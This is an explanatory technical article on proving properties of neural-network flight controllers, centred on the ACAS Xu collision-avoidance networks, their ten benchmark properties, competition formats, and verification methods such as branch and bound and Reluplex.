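# Verifying neural-network flight controllers: ACAS Xu, rocket landing and related benchmarks

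## Neural-network controllers and what a verifier proves about them

A controller repeatedly turns measurements of a vehicle and its surroundings into commands, such as a turn rate or a thrust, while the vehicle moves. It can be a formula, a stored table, or a program that solves an optimisation problem on board, and a trained neural network can replace any of these. Once training ends, the network is a fixed mathematical function, so one can try to prove whether its output is acceptable for every input in some range. This is called neural-network verification.

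ACAS Xu, the version of the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X for unmanned aircraft, has been a standard test for this work since 2017. It tracks another aircraft, the intruder, and advises the aircraft that carries it, the ownship, whether to turn. Researchers verify prototype networks that imitate an early version of the system's decision table, not the software of the fielded system.

### Why a small network

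The designers of ACAS Xu computed its decisions in advance by scoring five advisories at each point on a grid of distances, angles, speeds and times. The advisories are clear of conflict (no manoeuvre is necessary) and four turns: weak left, strong left, weak right and strong right. In flight, the computer finds the nearest grid point and picks the advisory with the best score. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) reports that the full table for horizontal manoeuvres took hundreds of gigabytes. Thinning the grid where the scores vary smoothly shrank the table by a factor of 180, but the remaining 120 million points still needed more than 2 gigabytes. A version under 120 megabytes would suit the older hardware that aircraft carry, and certifying new hardware is slow and expensive. Decision trees of up to 100 megabytes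 chose a different advisory from the table in over 6 percent of states. A neural network of 2.4 megabytes reproduced the scores more accurately.

In spaceflight, processor time is more often the scarce resource. Mission planners usually compute an optimal trajectory on the ground, and the onboard controller steers the craft back to it whenever it strays. It would be better to compute a new optimal plan from the craft's current state. Model predictive control does this by solving an optimisation problem at each step, carrying out the first action of the solution, and solving again. *Optimality Principles in Spacecraft Neural Guidance and Control* (Izzo, Blazquez and colleagues, 2023) attributes its limited use in space to weak onboard computers and to numerical solvers that may fail to converge. *Machine learning and evolutionary techniques in interplanetary trajectory design* (2018) cites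 an estimate of 0.7 seconds of processor time for a single optimal action during a planetary landing. A network trained on thousands of solved problems replaces that computation with one pass of multiplications and additions. It also needs very little memory. In the lunar-landing design of *Optimality-Informed Neural Networks for Lunar Landing Trajectory Optimization* (2026), the computer never has to hold more than 64 intermediate values at once.

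In both cases the network only approximates what it replaces, and nobody can tell from its weights where the approximation is poor. Izzo and colleagues describe how, in landing and transfer problems, small errors carry the craft into states that the training data did not cover, where the network's commands are worse and the flight becomes unstable.

Engineers usually check a controller by testing it. Julian and colleagues simulated millions of encounters, with varied geometries and sensor noise. But distance, angle and speed vary continuously, and a simulation covers only individual points. For a network with five inputs, testing every combination of 1,000 values per input would take 10¹⁵ evaluations, or about 32 years at a million a second, and would still give no information about the gaps between neighbouring points. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel,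 Lu and colleagues, 2019) quotes Edsger Dijkstra's remark that "testing shows the presence, not the absence of bugs". Ruling out errors in the gaps requires a limit on how much the output can change between one test point and the next, and a verifier mostly computes such limits.

### Networks, specifications and answers

The networks here are feed-forward: numbers enter at one end, pass through a sequence of layers and leave at the other end, with no loops. Write z₀ for the list of inputs. Layer i computes

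zᵢ = σ(Wᵢ zᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ),

where training has fixed the matrix Wᵢ (the weights) and the vector bᵢ (the biases). Each entry of zᵢ is the value of one neuron. The function σ, the activation function, acts on each neuron separately. Without it the whole network would collapse into a single linear formula. The last layer usually omits it, so that the outputs can take any value.

Two activation functions matter for flight controllers. The rectified linear unit (ReLU), max(0, z), leaves positive inputs unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. A ReLU neuron is "active" when its input is positive and "inactive" when its input is negative. The hyperbolic tangent (tanh) is a smooth S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to 1. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, meaning that its input space divides into finitely many flat-sided regions and the network follows a single linear formula on each. A tanh network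 has no such regions, which makes exact proof harder.

A specification, or property, consists of a set X of inputs and a set Y of acceptable outputs. It holds if the output f(x) lies in Y for every x in X. For a collision-avoidance network, X might contain every encounter in which the intruder is close and approaches from the left, while Y contains every set of scores in which "strong right" beats the other four advisories. Bunel and colleagues show how to reduce such a property to one number by adding a final layer that computes the margin by which the requirement holds. In this example, the margin is the gap between the scores of "strong right" and the next-best advisory. The property holds if the smallest margin in X is positive. An input with a negative margin is a counterexample, an encounter in which the network gives the wrong advisory.

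A verifier takes a network and a specification and returns one of three answers, which Liu, Strong and colleagues (2019) label "holds", "violated" and "unknown" in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*. "Holds" means that the network meets the specification for every input it covers, usually infinitely many. "Violated" means that at least one input breaks the specification, and a good verifier returns such an input. "Unknown" means that the verifier stopped without reaching a conclusion, which is not evidence either way.

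A verifier is sound if the property is true whenever the verifier returns "holds". It is complete if, given enough time, it always determines correctly whether the property holds. Safety depends on soundness, which is easy to achieve on its own, since a program that always returned "unknown" would be sound. Completeness takes computing time, and in practice even a complete verifier returns "unknown" when it reaches a time limit.

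Flight computers store numbers to a limited precision and round after each operation, but many verifiers model the network as if it computed with exact real numbers. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) treats this mismatch as a possible source of unsoundness. Rounding may break a property that holds only by a very small margin, though not one that holds by a comfortable margin.

### Open loop and closed loop

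The specification about an intruder on the left is open-loop. It covers only the network, which must produce a particular advisory for a given set of inputs. A closed-loop specification covers the network together with the vehicle it steers. Each command changes the vehicle's state, the new state becomes the next input, and the requirement applies to the whole resulting flight.

Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, ask whether two aircraft can come within 500 feet of each other horizontally after losing vertical separation, using a closed-loop analysis of a simplified system modelled on ACAS Xu. They start from a set of encounters and let both aircraft turn at any rate within stated limits, which for the ownship depend on the current advisory. If no sequence of advisories and turns brings the aircraft that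 close, the system is safe under those assumptions about how aircraft move.

Julian and Kochenderfer call open-loop properties of the first kind "sanity checks". A network might correctly advise a strong right turn, then a left turn a second later because the geometry and the previous advisory have changed, then a right turn again. The ownship would weave along its original path towards the intruder, even though each advisory could satisfy the open-loop specification that covers it. Conversely, violating an open-loop property does not necessarily make the system unsafe, because the counterexample may describe an encounter that no real flight would reach, or a bad advisory that the next one corrects in time.

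Closed-loop proofs are harder because errors build up. If xₜ is the state at step t, π the network and f the laws of motion, then xₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ, π(xₜ)). A verifier starts with a set of possible states, computes a reachable set that is sure to contain every state one step later, and repeats the calculation from that set. In practice each reachable set is somewhat too large, and the excess carries over into the next step. After many steps the computed set may overlap the collision zone even though no actual flight enters it, and the verifier can then return only "unknown". *Closing the Loop* (2026) points out that an open-loop verifier avoids this difficulty because it leaves out the vehicle's motion.

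### A worked example

The main ideas behind verification fit in a network with one input and two neurons:

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), for x between −1 and 1.

The claim is that y never exceeds 1.5. A person can see that this is true because y is the absolute value of x, which never exceeds 1. A verifier has to prove it from the network's layers.

The basic tool is bound propagation, which starts from limits on the inputs and computes limits on each neuron, layer by layer, up to the output. The simplest version uses intervals. Since x lies in [−1, 1], ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) both lie in [0, 1], so their sum y lies in [0, 2].

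This result is correct, because every true value of y lies in [0, 2], but it neither proves nor disproves the property, because the upper limit is above 1.5 and we have no counterexample. The interval is too wide because the calculation treats the two neurons as independent. Reaching 2 would require both neurons to equal 1 at the same x, but the first reaches 1 only at x = 1 and the second only at x = −1.

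Now cut the input range at zero and repeat the calculation on each half.

| Range of x | ReLU(x) | ReLU(−x) | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| [−1, 1] | [0, 1] | [0, 1] | [0, 2] |
| [−1, 0] | 0 | [0, 1] | [0, 1] |
| [0, 1] | [0, 1] | 0 | [0, 1] |

On both halves y is at most 1. The halves cover the whole range, so the claim holds.

This procedure is called branch and bound. In the general form set out by Bunel and colleagues, the verifier keeps a list of unsettled subproblems, starting with the original problem. It takes one from the list and computes bounds for it. If the bounds prove the claim for that subproblem, the verifier discards it. If the verifier finds a point that violates the claim, the search ends. Otherwise, it splits the subproblem into smaller ones and adds them to the list. The claim is proved when the list is empty.

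Zero was a lucky place to cut. If the verifier had cut at 0.6 instead, the right-hand piece would have passed at once, but the intervals would have given a limit of 0.6 + 1 = 1.6 on [−1, 0.6], which is slightly too high. Another cut at −0.2 would complete the proof, with limits of 1 on [−1, −0.2] and 0.8 on [−0.2, 0.6]. A poor choice of cut therefore slows verification but doesn't make the proof invalid, and designers of verifiers put much effort into choosing cuts well.

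The verifier can also split on whether a ReLU is active, starting with the first neuron. If that neuron is inactive, it outputs 0 and y is at most 1. If it is active, then x ≥ 0. If the verifier applies this condition only to the first neuron, the second neuron still ranges over [0, 1] and the limit on y is still 2. The verifier must also apply the condition to the second neuron, whose input −x then cannot be positive. The second neuron must therefore be inactive, so y equals x and is at most 1.

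The two methods make the same cut in this tiny network but different cuts in larger ones. Splitting an input always produces boxes, such as "speed between 200 and 400 feet per second", and the tighter limits carry through to every later layer. Fixing a ReLU as active or inactive cuts the input space where that neuron's own input crosses zero, which may be along a slanted line or, for a neuron deep in the network, a bent surface. The resulting pieces have awkward shapes, but the network is simpler on each of them. Once every ReLU is fixed, the network is a linear formula that standard methods can check exactly, which is why splitting on ReLUs can give a complete verifier. *Learning to Split* (2025) notes that N neurons allow up to 2ᴺ combinations of active and inactive, or about 10⁹⁰ for 300 neurons, which is too many to check. The method is still usable because bounds often show that a neuron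 is always active or always inactive on the part in question, so it needs no split.

Whether input splitting or ReLU splitting works better depends mostly on the number of inputs. An image has thousands of pixels, and halving the range of one barely helps, so *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* (2022) splits only on ReLUs. Flight controllers tend to have a handful of inputs, which suits input splitting. *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (2023) notes that input splitting also works with any activation function, including tanh. For closed-loop questions, the equivalent of input splitting is to divide the set of starting states.

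Better bounds can also make a split unnecessary. Instead of an interval, the verifier can keep a pair of straight lines in x, one above each neuron's output and one below it. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, give the rule for a ReLU whose input z runs from a negative limit l to a positive limit u: the output never exceeds u(z − l)/(u − l), the straight line joining the two ends of the graph. In the example this gives

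ReLU(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2 and ReLU(−x) ≤ (1 − x)/2.

When the verifier adds the two lines, the x terms cancel, giving y ≤ 1 on the whole range without splitting it. The lines preserve the fact that one neuron falls as the other rises, which the intervals lost. Lines alone are rarely enough for larger networks, because each line leaves some slack and the slack accumulates over the layers. The verifier then goes back to splitting, since shorter ranges allow tighter lines.

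Li and colleagues also describe a sensible order of work. The verifier first looks for a counterexample by starting from many points and moving each in the direction that most reduces the margin. It then computes bounds once for the whole input set. It starts the computationally intensive splitting only if both steps fail, and it keeps searching for counterexamples as the pieces shrink. If time runs out first, the answer is "unknown".

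### What makes a useful benchmark

To compare verifiers, researchers need to run them on the same problems. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) define an instance as one network, one specification and one time limit, and a benchmark as a set of related instances.

The first requirement is a shared file format. The competition stores networks in ONNX, a general format for trained models, and specifications in VNN-LIB, a language made for them. A VNN-LIB file lists limits on the inputs and conditions on the outputs. In the competition, those conditions describe a counterexample, so a verifier proves the property by showing that no input within the limits produces an output that meets them. Roy and colleagues report that version 1.0 of VNN-LIB had no precise grammar and that different verifiers came to accept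 incompatible variants. Version 1.0 also gave no way to state whether the numbers were exact or rounded. Version 2.0, which appeared in 2026, has a formal grammar and requires each specification to declare its number types.

Answers must also be checkable, which is difficult because the right answer usually isn't known beforehand. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but a bare "holds" comes with nothing to run. When two verifiers disagree, the competition therefore puts the burden of proof on the one that reports a violation. If its counterexample is valid, the property is false. A correct answer earns 10 points and an incorrect one loses 150, which discourages guessing.

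Rounding complicates even this check. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that missed the specification by a small tolerance, so in principle one verifier could prove a property while another "refuted" it, and both would count as correct. Under the 2026 rules, the input must meet the specification exactly. If the output meets it only to within 0.0001, the verifier still earns its points, but the counterexample does not count against verifiers that reported a proof.

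Finally, the questions need a range of difficulty, because a benchmark is uninformative if every verifier solves it in a second or if none can solve it. The competition also limits the choice by allowing six hours in total for each benchmark, enough for six one-hour instances or a hundred 3.6-minute ones. Larger networks are generally harder to verify, but Bunel and colleagues found that difficulty also depends on the size of the input set, so one network can supply both easy and hard questions. Difficulty also depends on the limit to be proved. For the two-neuron network above, one pass of interval bounds proves that y is at most 2.5, but proving a limit of 1.5 with the same bounds requires a split, and the single test point x = 1 disproves a limit of 0.9.

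## The ACAS Xu networks and their ten properties

The ACAS Xu benchmark combines 45 small ReLU networks with ten properties. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) wrote the properties in *Reluplex* to test a new verifier, also named Reluplex, on networks from an early prototype of the system. Sheikhi and Bak (2023) still counted the networks among the most widely used tests for open-loop verification in *Closed-Loop ACAS Xu Neural Network Verification*. The properties are conditions on scores, so understanding them requires knowing something about where the scores come from.

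### How the scores arise

The designers of ACAS Xu treated collision avoidance as a Markov decision process. In such a model a system is always in some state, an agent chooses an action, and chance then decides the next state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. Here the state describes the encounter and the actions are the five advisories. The model charges a heavy penalty for a collision and lighter ones for disruptive alerts. The score of action a in state s adds the immediate reward or penalty r to the best score available afterwards, averaged over the possible next states s′:

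Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) · max Q(s′, a′),

where the maximum runs over the next actions a′. Dynamic programming finds scores that satisfy this equation in every state, by computing each state's scores from those of the states that can follow it. A penalty thus spreads back to the states that lead to it, and "clear of conflict" loses points well before two aircraft on a collision course are close.

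Noisy sensors never measure the state exactly, so ACAS Xu uses a filter to produce a set of weighted possible states, according to Julian and colleagues. The system then picks the advisory with the best weighted average score. This choice depends on the sizes of the five scores as well as their order.

Seven variables describe a state. The thinned table stores five scores at each of its 120 million grid points, or 600 million numbers in all.

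### Training a network to keep the right advisory

Julian and colleagues first trained a single network with seven inputs and about 600,000 parameters to reproduce the thinned table. The usual training loss for such a task is the mean squared error, the average squared difference between the predicted and true scores. It works badly here because the best two advisories often have nearly equal scores.

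Suppose the table scores a weak left turn 10.0 and a strong left turn 9.8, and the higher score wins. Two networks can have the same mean squared error, with each score off by 0.15, and still give different advisories. A network that outputs 9.85 for weak left and 9.95 for strong left changes the advisory to strong left, while one that outputs 10.15 and 9.65 keeps it at weak left.

The remedy was an asymmetric loss. Let e be the network's score minus the table's score, and let k be a fixed factor greater than 1. The loss is then e² multiplied by a weight:

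| Advisory | Network's score too low (e < 0) | Network's score too high (e > 0) |
|---|---|---|
| The table's best | 4k | 1 |
| Each of the other four | 1 | k |

The asymmetric loss penalizes errors that could change the advisory more heavily than errors that reinforce it. The factor of 4 compensates for the four losing advisories for each winning one. In states where the table advises a turn, the network trained with mean squared error gave the same advisory as the table 72 to 74 percent of the time, and the asymmetric loss raised this to between 90 and 94 percent. Training the network only to predict the right advisory would also have preserved the choice, but it would have discarded the scores that the system needs for its weighted averages.

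The asymmetric loss pushes the best score away from the others, which interfered with the adjustments ACAS Xu makes to the scores in flight. After a strong turn, for example, ACAS Xu lowers the scores of "clear of conflict" and of weak turns so that the strong alert does not end too early. With wider gaps between the scores, these adjustments changed the network's advisory less often than the table's. Julian and colleagues therefore applied the adjustments before determining which advisory the loss should treat as the best.

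The table abruptly lowers the score of "clear of conflict" when the previous advisory was a turn and straight flight would bring the aircraft within 4,000 feet of each other. A network represents a continuous function and reproduces such a jump poorly, so Julian and colleagues also left this penalty out of the training data and subtracted it from the network's output afterwards.

### Why there are 45 networks

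The single network was small enough but too slow, taking 50 times as long as a table lookup. One evaluation took 0.6 milliseconds on a modern computer, and an aircraft's older hardware would have to perform hundreds within a second, because up to 30 intruders may be present and each has several possible states. Julian and colleagues tried deleting the weakest connections, but the advisories changed substantially once more than about 60 percent were gone, so the possible speedup was too small.

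Splitting the job among several networks worked better. Two of the seven variables take only a few values in the table. The previous advisory has five, and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation has nine. Julian and colleagues divided the training data into the 5 × 9 = 45 combinations and trained a separate network, about fifty times smaller, on each. Only one network has to run for each state, and a decision took 3 percent less time than with the table.

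Each of the 45 networks trains on about 2.7 million of the 120 million grid points, spread over five dimensions, which is an average of only 19 values per input. It interpolates between those values, and a verifier checks the interpolated outputs as well as those at the grid points.

The benchmark networks follow the same plan but differ in size and scoring from those in the paper by Julian and colleagues, which have 45 neurons in each hidden layer and give the best advisory the highest score. Katz and colleagues report that the benchmark networks have 300 ReLU neurons in six hidden layers, or 50 per layer. In these networks, the best advisory has the lowest score.

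### Inputs and outputs

Each benchmark network has five inputs. The ranges, offsets and scales below come from *Explore ACAS Xu Neural Networks*, a guide by MathWorks, the company that makes MATLAB. The offsets and scales matter for writing a property into a competition file.

| Input | Meaning | Range | Offset | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ρ | Distance to the intruder, in feet | 0 to 60,760 | 19,791.091 | 60,261 |
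| θ | Direction of the intruder relative to the ownship's heading, in radians | −π to π | 0 | 2π |
| ψ | Intruder's heading relative to the ownship's heading, in radians | −π to π | 0 | 2π |
| v_own | Speed of the ownship, in feet per second | 100 to 1,200 | 650 | 1,100 |
| v_int | Speed of the intruder, in feet per second | 0 to 1,200 | 600 | 1,200 |

Both angles run counterclockwise, so a positive θ puts the intruder on the left. The two aircraft fly in the same direction when ψ is zero and in opposite directions when ψ is π or −π. The greatest distance is about ten nautical miles. In the closed-loop tests that Sheikhi and Bak propose, the system advises clear of conflict beyond that distance.

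The inputs pass through the six hidden layers to five outputs, one score for each advisory. Katz and colleagues count eight layers because they include the inputs and outputs. Each network has 13,305 weights and biases, so all 45 together have just under 600,000. At four bytes each, these take up 2.4 megabytes, which agrees with Katz and colleagues' figure of less than 3 megabytes. Sheikhi and Bak give 5 megabytes, which would be consistent with eight-byte numbers.

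In the network name Nₓ,ᵧ, x is the position of the previous advisory in the list clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left, strong right. The index y is the position of τ, the time to loss of vertical separation, in the list 0, 1, 5, 10, 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 seconds. N₂,₃ is therefore the network for a previous weak left advisory and τ = 5 seconds. When the aircraft fly at the same altitude, τ stays at zero, so the system switches among only five of the networks as its advisories change.

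### The ten properties

The table restates the definitions in the appendix to *Reluplex*. COC stands for clear of conflict, and π for 3.141592. Where the table gives only one limit for an input, the other limit is the end of that input's range.

| No. | In words | Inputs | Networks | Condition on the scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | For a distant and much slower intruder, the COC score stays under a fixed limit | ρ ≥ 55,947.691; v_own ≥ 1,145; v_int ≤ 60 | All 45 | COC is at most 1,500 |
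| 2 | In the same encounters, COC never ranks as the worst advisory | As for property 1 | The 36 with x ≥ 2 | COC is not the highest |
| 3 | With an intruder straight ahead and approaching, the network does not advise COC | ρ 1,500 to 1,800; θ −0.06 to 0.06; ψ ≥ 3.10; v_own ≥ 980; v_int ≥ 960 | All except N₁,₇, N₁,₈ and N₁,₉ | COC is not the lowest |
| 4 | With a slower intruder straight ahead, flying the same way, the network does not advise COC | ρ 1,500 to 1,800; θ −0.06 to 0.06; ψ = 0; v_own ≥ 1,000; v_int 700 to 800 | All except N₁,₇, N₁,₈ and N₁,₉ | COC is not the lowest |
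| 5 | With a near intruder approaching from the left, the network advises a strong right turn | ρ 250 to 400; θ 0.2 to 0.4; ψ −π to −π + 0.005; v_own 100 to 400; v_int 0 to 400 | N₁,₁ | Strong right is the lowest |
| 6 | With the intruder far enough away, the network advises COC | ρ 12,000 to 62,000; θ −π to −0.7 or 0.7 to π; ψ −π to −π + 0.005; v_own 100 to 1,200; v_int 0 to 1,200 | N₁,₁ | COC is the lowest |
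| 7 | With a large vertical separation, the network never advises a strong turn | ρ 0 to 60,760; θ and ψ −π to π; v_own 100 to 1,200; v_int 0 to 1,200 | N₁,₉ | Neither strong turn is the lowest |
| 8 | With a large vertical separation after a weak left turn, the network advises COC or another weak left | ρ 0 to 60,760; θ −π to −0.75π; ψ −0.1 to 0.1; v_own and v_int 600 to 1,200 | N₂,₉ | COC or weak left is the lowest |
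| 9 | With an intruder nearby, the network advises a strong left turn even after a weak right | ρ 2,000 to 7,000; θ −0.4 to −0.14; ψ −π to −π + 0.01; v_own 100 to 150; v_int 0 to 150 | N₃,₃ | Strong left is the lowest |
| 10 | With a far-away intruder, the network advises COC even after a strong left turn | ρ 36,000 to 60,760; θ 0.7 to π; ψ −π to −π + 0.01; v_own 900 to 1,200; v_int 600 to 1,200 | N₄,₅ | COC is the lowest |

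Only property 1 limits the size of a score. Properties 3, 4 and 7 forbid one or two advisories. Property 2 is a much weaker prohibition, which allows the network to advise any turn provided that it does not rank "clear of conflict" behind all four turns. Properties 5, 6, 9 and 10 each require one particular advisory, and property 8 accepts either of two.

A verifier looks for counterexamples, and the number of cases it must rule out depends on the property. An input violates property 3 only if "clear of conflict" scores lower than all four turns, so there is one case with four inequalities. An input violates property 5 if any of the other four advisories scores lower than "strong right", which makes four cases. Property 6 also has four cases, but its inputs form two boxes, one with the intruder to the left and one with it to the right, so there are eight combinations. An input violates property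 7 if either strong turn scores lower than all the other advisories, which makes two cases.

A verifier that accepts only a single comparison can still handle all of these. MathWorks' *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks* adds layers that merge several scores into one, using the identity max(a, b) = a + ReLU(b − a). The extended network is still a ReLU network, with one output for the permitted advisories and one for the forbidden ones.

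### From ten properties to 186 instances

In the original, property 1 applies to 45 networks, property 2 to 36, properties 3 and 4 to 42 each, and the remaining six to one network each, for a total of 171 instances. *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (2023) describes the annual competition's version of the benchmark, which applies properties 1 to 4 to all 45 networks and the other six to one network each, giving 4 × 45 + 6 = 186 instances. If every instance ran to its limit of 116 seconds, the benchmark would take almost exactly the six hours that the competition allows.

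In the original, properties 3 and 4 do not cover the three networks for a previous advisory of "clear of conflict" and a τ of 60, 80 or 100 seconds. This is probably because "clear of conflict" is a sensible answer there. The intruder may be straight ahead and only 1,500 feet away, but it is well above or below the ownship and will stay so for at least a minute, by which time the aircraft will have passed each other. The system also has no existing alert to continue. When MathWorks ran both properties on all 45 networks, only these three violated either.

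Some research papers kept the exceptions. *ReluDiff* (Paulsen, Wang and Wang, 2020), for instance, used 42 networks for each of the two properties. The number of instances solved in such a paper is not directly comparable with a competition result, because the competition includes six more instances, all with the answer "violated".

### Property 1 as a competition instance

The limits in property 1 look odd. Nobody would choose 55,947.691 feet as the definition of "distant". The number makes sense once the inputs are in the units that the competition uses, which come from subtracting the offset and dividing by the scale:

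(55,947.691 − 19,791.091) / 60,261 = 36,156.6 / 60,261 = 0.6.

The limits on speed become round numbers too: (1,145 − 650) / 1,100 = 0.45 for the ownship, and (60 − 600) / 1,200 = −0.45 for the intruder. The property evidently began as a box in rescaled units, which someone then translated into feet and seconds. With the ends of the input ranges filled in, the complete box is:

| Input | Physical limits | Rescaled limits |
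|---|---|---|
| ρ | 55,947.691 to 60,760 | 0.6 to 0.6799 |
| θ | −π to π | −0.5 to 0.5 |
| ψ | −π to π | −0.5 to 0.5 |
| v_own | 1,145 to 1,200 | 0.45 to 0.5 |
| v_int | 0 to 60 | −0.5 to −0.45 |

The bounds on the inputs are part of what a property states. *SpecRepair* (2021) writes the same property with no upper limit on the distance or the ownship's speed. Taken literally, that would require a proof about aircraft at any distance and any speed, however large, far outside the networks' training data.

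The output limit must also be rescaled. All five scores share an offset of 7.52 and a scale of 373.95, so the limit of 1,500 becomes (1,500 − 7.52) / 373.95, or about 3.991. The property requires the score for "clear of conflict" to stay at or below this value. A competition file describes a counterexample, so it requires the five inputs to lie in the box and the score for "clear of conflict" to be above 3.991. Papers often report a proof that no such input exists as "unsat", short for unsatisfiable, and a counterexample as "sat". The same file is used for all 45 networks.

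Paulsen and colleagues give the range of the rescaled scores as −0.5 to 0.5, which corresponds to a top score of about 195 in the original units. The limit of 1,500 is nearly eight times that, so Property 1 rules out only a very large value in one output. A network could satisfy it and still advise a strong turn away from an intruder nine miles off.

### Differing copies and restatements

The networks are available in two versions, which MathWorks notes are equivalent. The files in the original release take inputs in feet, radians and feet per second, while the competition's files take rescaled inputs and return rescaled scores. Nothing in a file prevents a user from combining one version with the other's limits, and this mistake can make a property appear to have been verified. For example, if someone uses the competition's networks with correctly rescaled inputs but leaves the output limit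 at 1,500, property 1 becomes almost trivial to prove, because those networks produce scores of around one half at most. The other nine properties only compare scores with one another. Rescaling the outputs does not affect these comparisons, because all five scores have the same offset and the same positive scale, but wrong inputs would still invalidate the result.

MathWorks adds a third variant by multiplying the final layer by −1, because its software treats the highest score as the network's choice. Every "lowest" in the table of properties then becomes "highest", and property 1 requires a score of at least −1,500.

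Property 2 is especially easy to misread because the advisory with the lowest score wins. For a distant and much slower intruder, the property's formal condition is that "the score for COC is not the maximal score", which means that "clear of conflict" (COC) is never the worst choice. A reader who assumes that the highest score wins would wrongly conclude that the property forbids "clear of conflict" when the intruder is far away.

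Later papers mostly keep the wording but not always the list of networks or the exact condition:

- *Fast Neural Network Verification via Shadow Prices* (2019) leaves out N₄,₂ and N₅,₃, which reduces the 36 networks to 34, while the competition uses all 45.
- *Fast Falsification of Neural Networks using Property Directed Testing* (2021) requires some turn to score strictly higher than "clear of conflict", whereas *SpecRepair* also accepts a tie.
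- *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* (2018) repeats the original and adds five properties of its own. One of them, number 12, covers the same encounters but requires "clear of conflict" to have the lowest score, which is a far stronger demand.

Other properties have also been misstated. *UR4NNV* (2024) extends the distance in property 5 to 500 feet instead of 400, and its formal version of property 9 requires a strong right turn, although the description beside it says strong left. The distance in property 6 runs from 12,000 to 6,000 feet, which is an empty range. MathWorks lists an intruder speed of 0 to 400 feet per second for property 4, where the original has 700 to 800. These errors may be only in the text and not in the code, but anyone comparing results needs to check the files that the verifier received.

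### Who chose the properties, and what they leave out

The five people who wrote the properties were all at Stanford University. Two of them, Kyle Julian and Mykel Kochenderfer, had also worked on compressing the table. Katz and colleagues thank a Federal Aviation Administration official for comments, but they present the properties as realistic tests for a verifier and do not derive them from a certification standard.

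They had three aims: no unnecessary turns, no inconsistent patches inside a region where one advisory should apply, and no strong alerts when τ is large. The second aim came from maps that colour each possible position of the intruder according to the network's advisory. These maps show large uniform areas, but they are based only on sampled points. Properties 5 and 9 each check a small part of such an area.

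Not every property turned out to be a real requirement. Reluplex found violations of property 2 in 35 of the 36 networks, but this behaviour was later judged acceptable. The networks are biased towards the previous advisory, so after advising a turn they may continue to advise one even when the intruder is far away.

The properties also cover little of the input space. Except for property 7, which spans the entire input range of its one network, no property covers much more than 0.1 percent of the range by volume. Only properties 1 to 4 apply to 40 of the 45 networks, and together their boxes make up about 0.02 percent of each network's input range. Volume is a crude measure, since some encounters are far more common or more dangerous than others, but the properties also leave out some kinds of encounter. Apart from properties 1 and 2, which concern distant intruders, and property 7, every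 property concerns aircraft on nearly parallel tracks, flying in the same or opposite directions. No property requires a particular response to a nearby intruder that crosses the ownship's path at a right angle.

Each property also applies only to the scores from a single evaluation of one network. In the design Julian and colleagues describe, the system averages scores over several possible states, adjusts them, and combines them when there is more than one intruder. The final advisory may therefore differ from the one a single evaluation would give.

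Above all, none of the ten properties requires the networks to prevent collisions. Property 3, for example, requires an alert when the aircraft approach each other head-on at a combined speed of at least 1,940 feet per second from no more than 1,800 feet away. They meet in less than a second, and in that time even an immediate strong turn of 3 degrees per second would move the ownship sideways by little more than 20 feet. If the aircraft are at the same altitude, the alert comes too late to help. Katz and colleagues left it to future work to show that following the advisories avoids collisions, which requires a model of how the aircraft move.

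## How verifiers came to solve the ACAS Xu properties

Reluplex, the first verifier to attempt the ten properties, solved 166 of the 171 instances in about ten days of total computing time. By 2020, a program on a laptop could settle properties 1 to 4 on the same 45 networks in under ten minutes per instance. The improvement came from better ways of handling ReLUs and from methods that exploit the networks' small number of inputs.

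### Reluplex: repair first, split later

According to Katz and colleagues, earlier verifiers for neural networks could handle only a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 neurons. General-purpose solvers also struggled with the 300 neurons of an ACAS Xu network. Katz and colleagues tested five of them on eight simple problems involving two of the networks, with a limit of four hours. Each problem was to determine whether a particular output could reach a particular value. Two solvers solved none of the problems, two solved two each, and the optimisation program Gurobi solved three. Gurobi took about a second when it didn't have to treat the two states of a ReLU as separate cases, and otherwise ran out of time. Reluplex solved all eight, taking at most 93 seconds on each.

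Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for finding values that satisfy a set of linear equations and keep every variable within given limits. When a variable is outside its limits, simplex moves it back and adjusts other variables so that the equations still hold. If no other variable can be adjusted within its limits to allow this, the problem has no solution.

Simplex can directly handle the linear constraints from a network's weights and a property's limits, but not the ReLUs, which are nonlinear. Reluplex therefore represents each ReLU by two variables, the neuron's input and output, and lets them temporarily violate the rule that the output equals max(0, input). It first repairs variables that are outside their limits, then repairs ReLU pairs that violate the rule, and repeats.

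Katz and colleagues demonstrate this on the two-neuron network from the earlier example, y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). They ask whether any x between 0 and 1 gives a y between 0.5 and 1. The first neuron has input p and output p⁺, and the second has input q and output q⁺. The equations are p = x, q = −x and y = p⁺ + q⁺. All variables start at zero.

| Step | x | p | p⁺ | q | q⁺ | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
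| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Raise y to its lower limit | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Restore y = p⁺ + q⁺ | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Repair the first ReLU | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Restore p = x | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Restore q = −x | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

In the last row, every equation and both ReLU constraints hold, and every variable is within its limits, so x = 0.5 is a solution. Reluplex found it without splitting on either ReLU.

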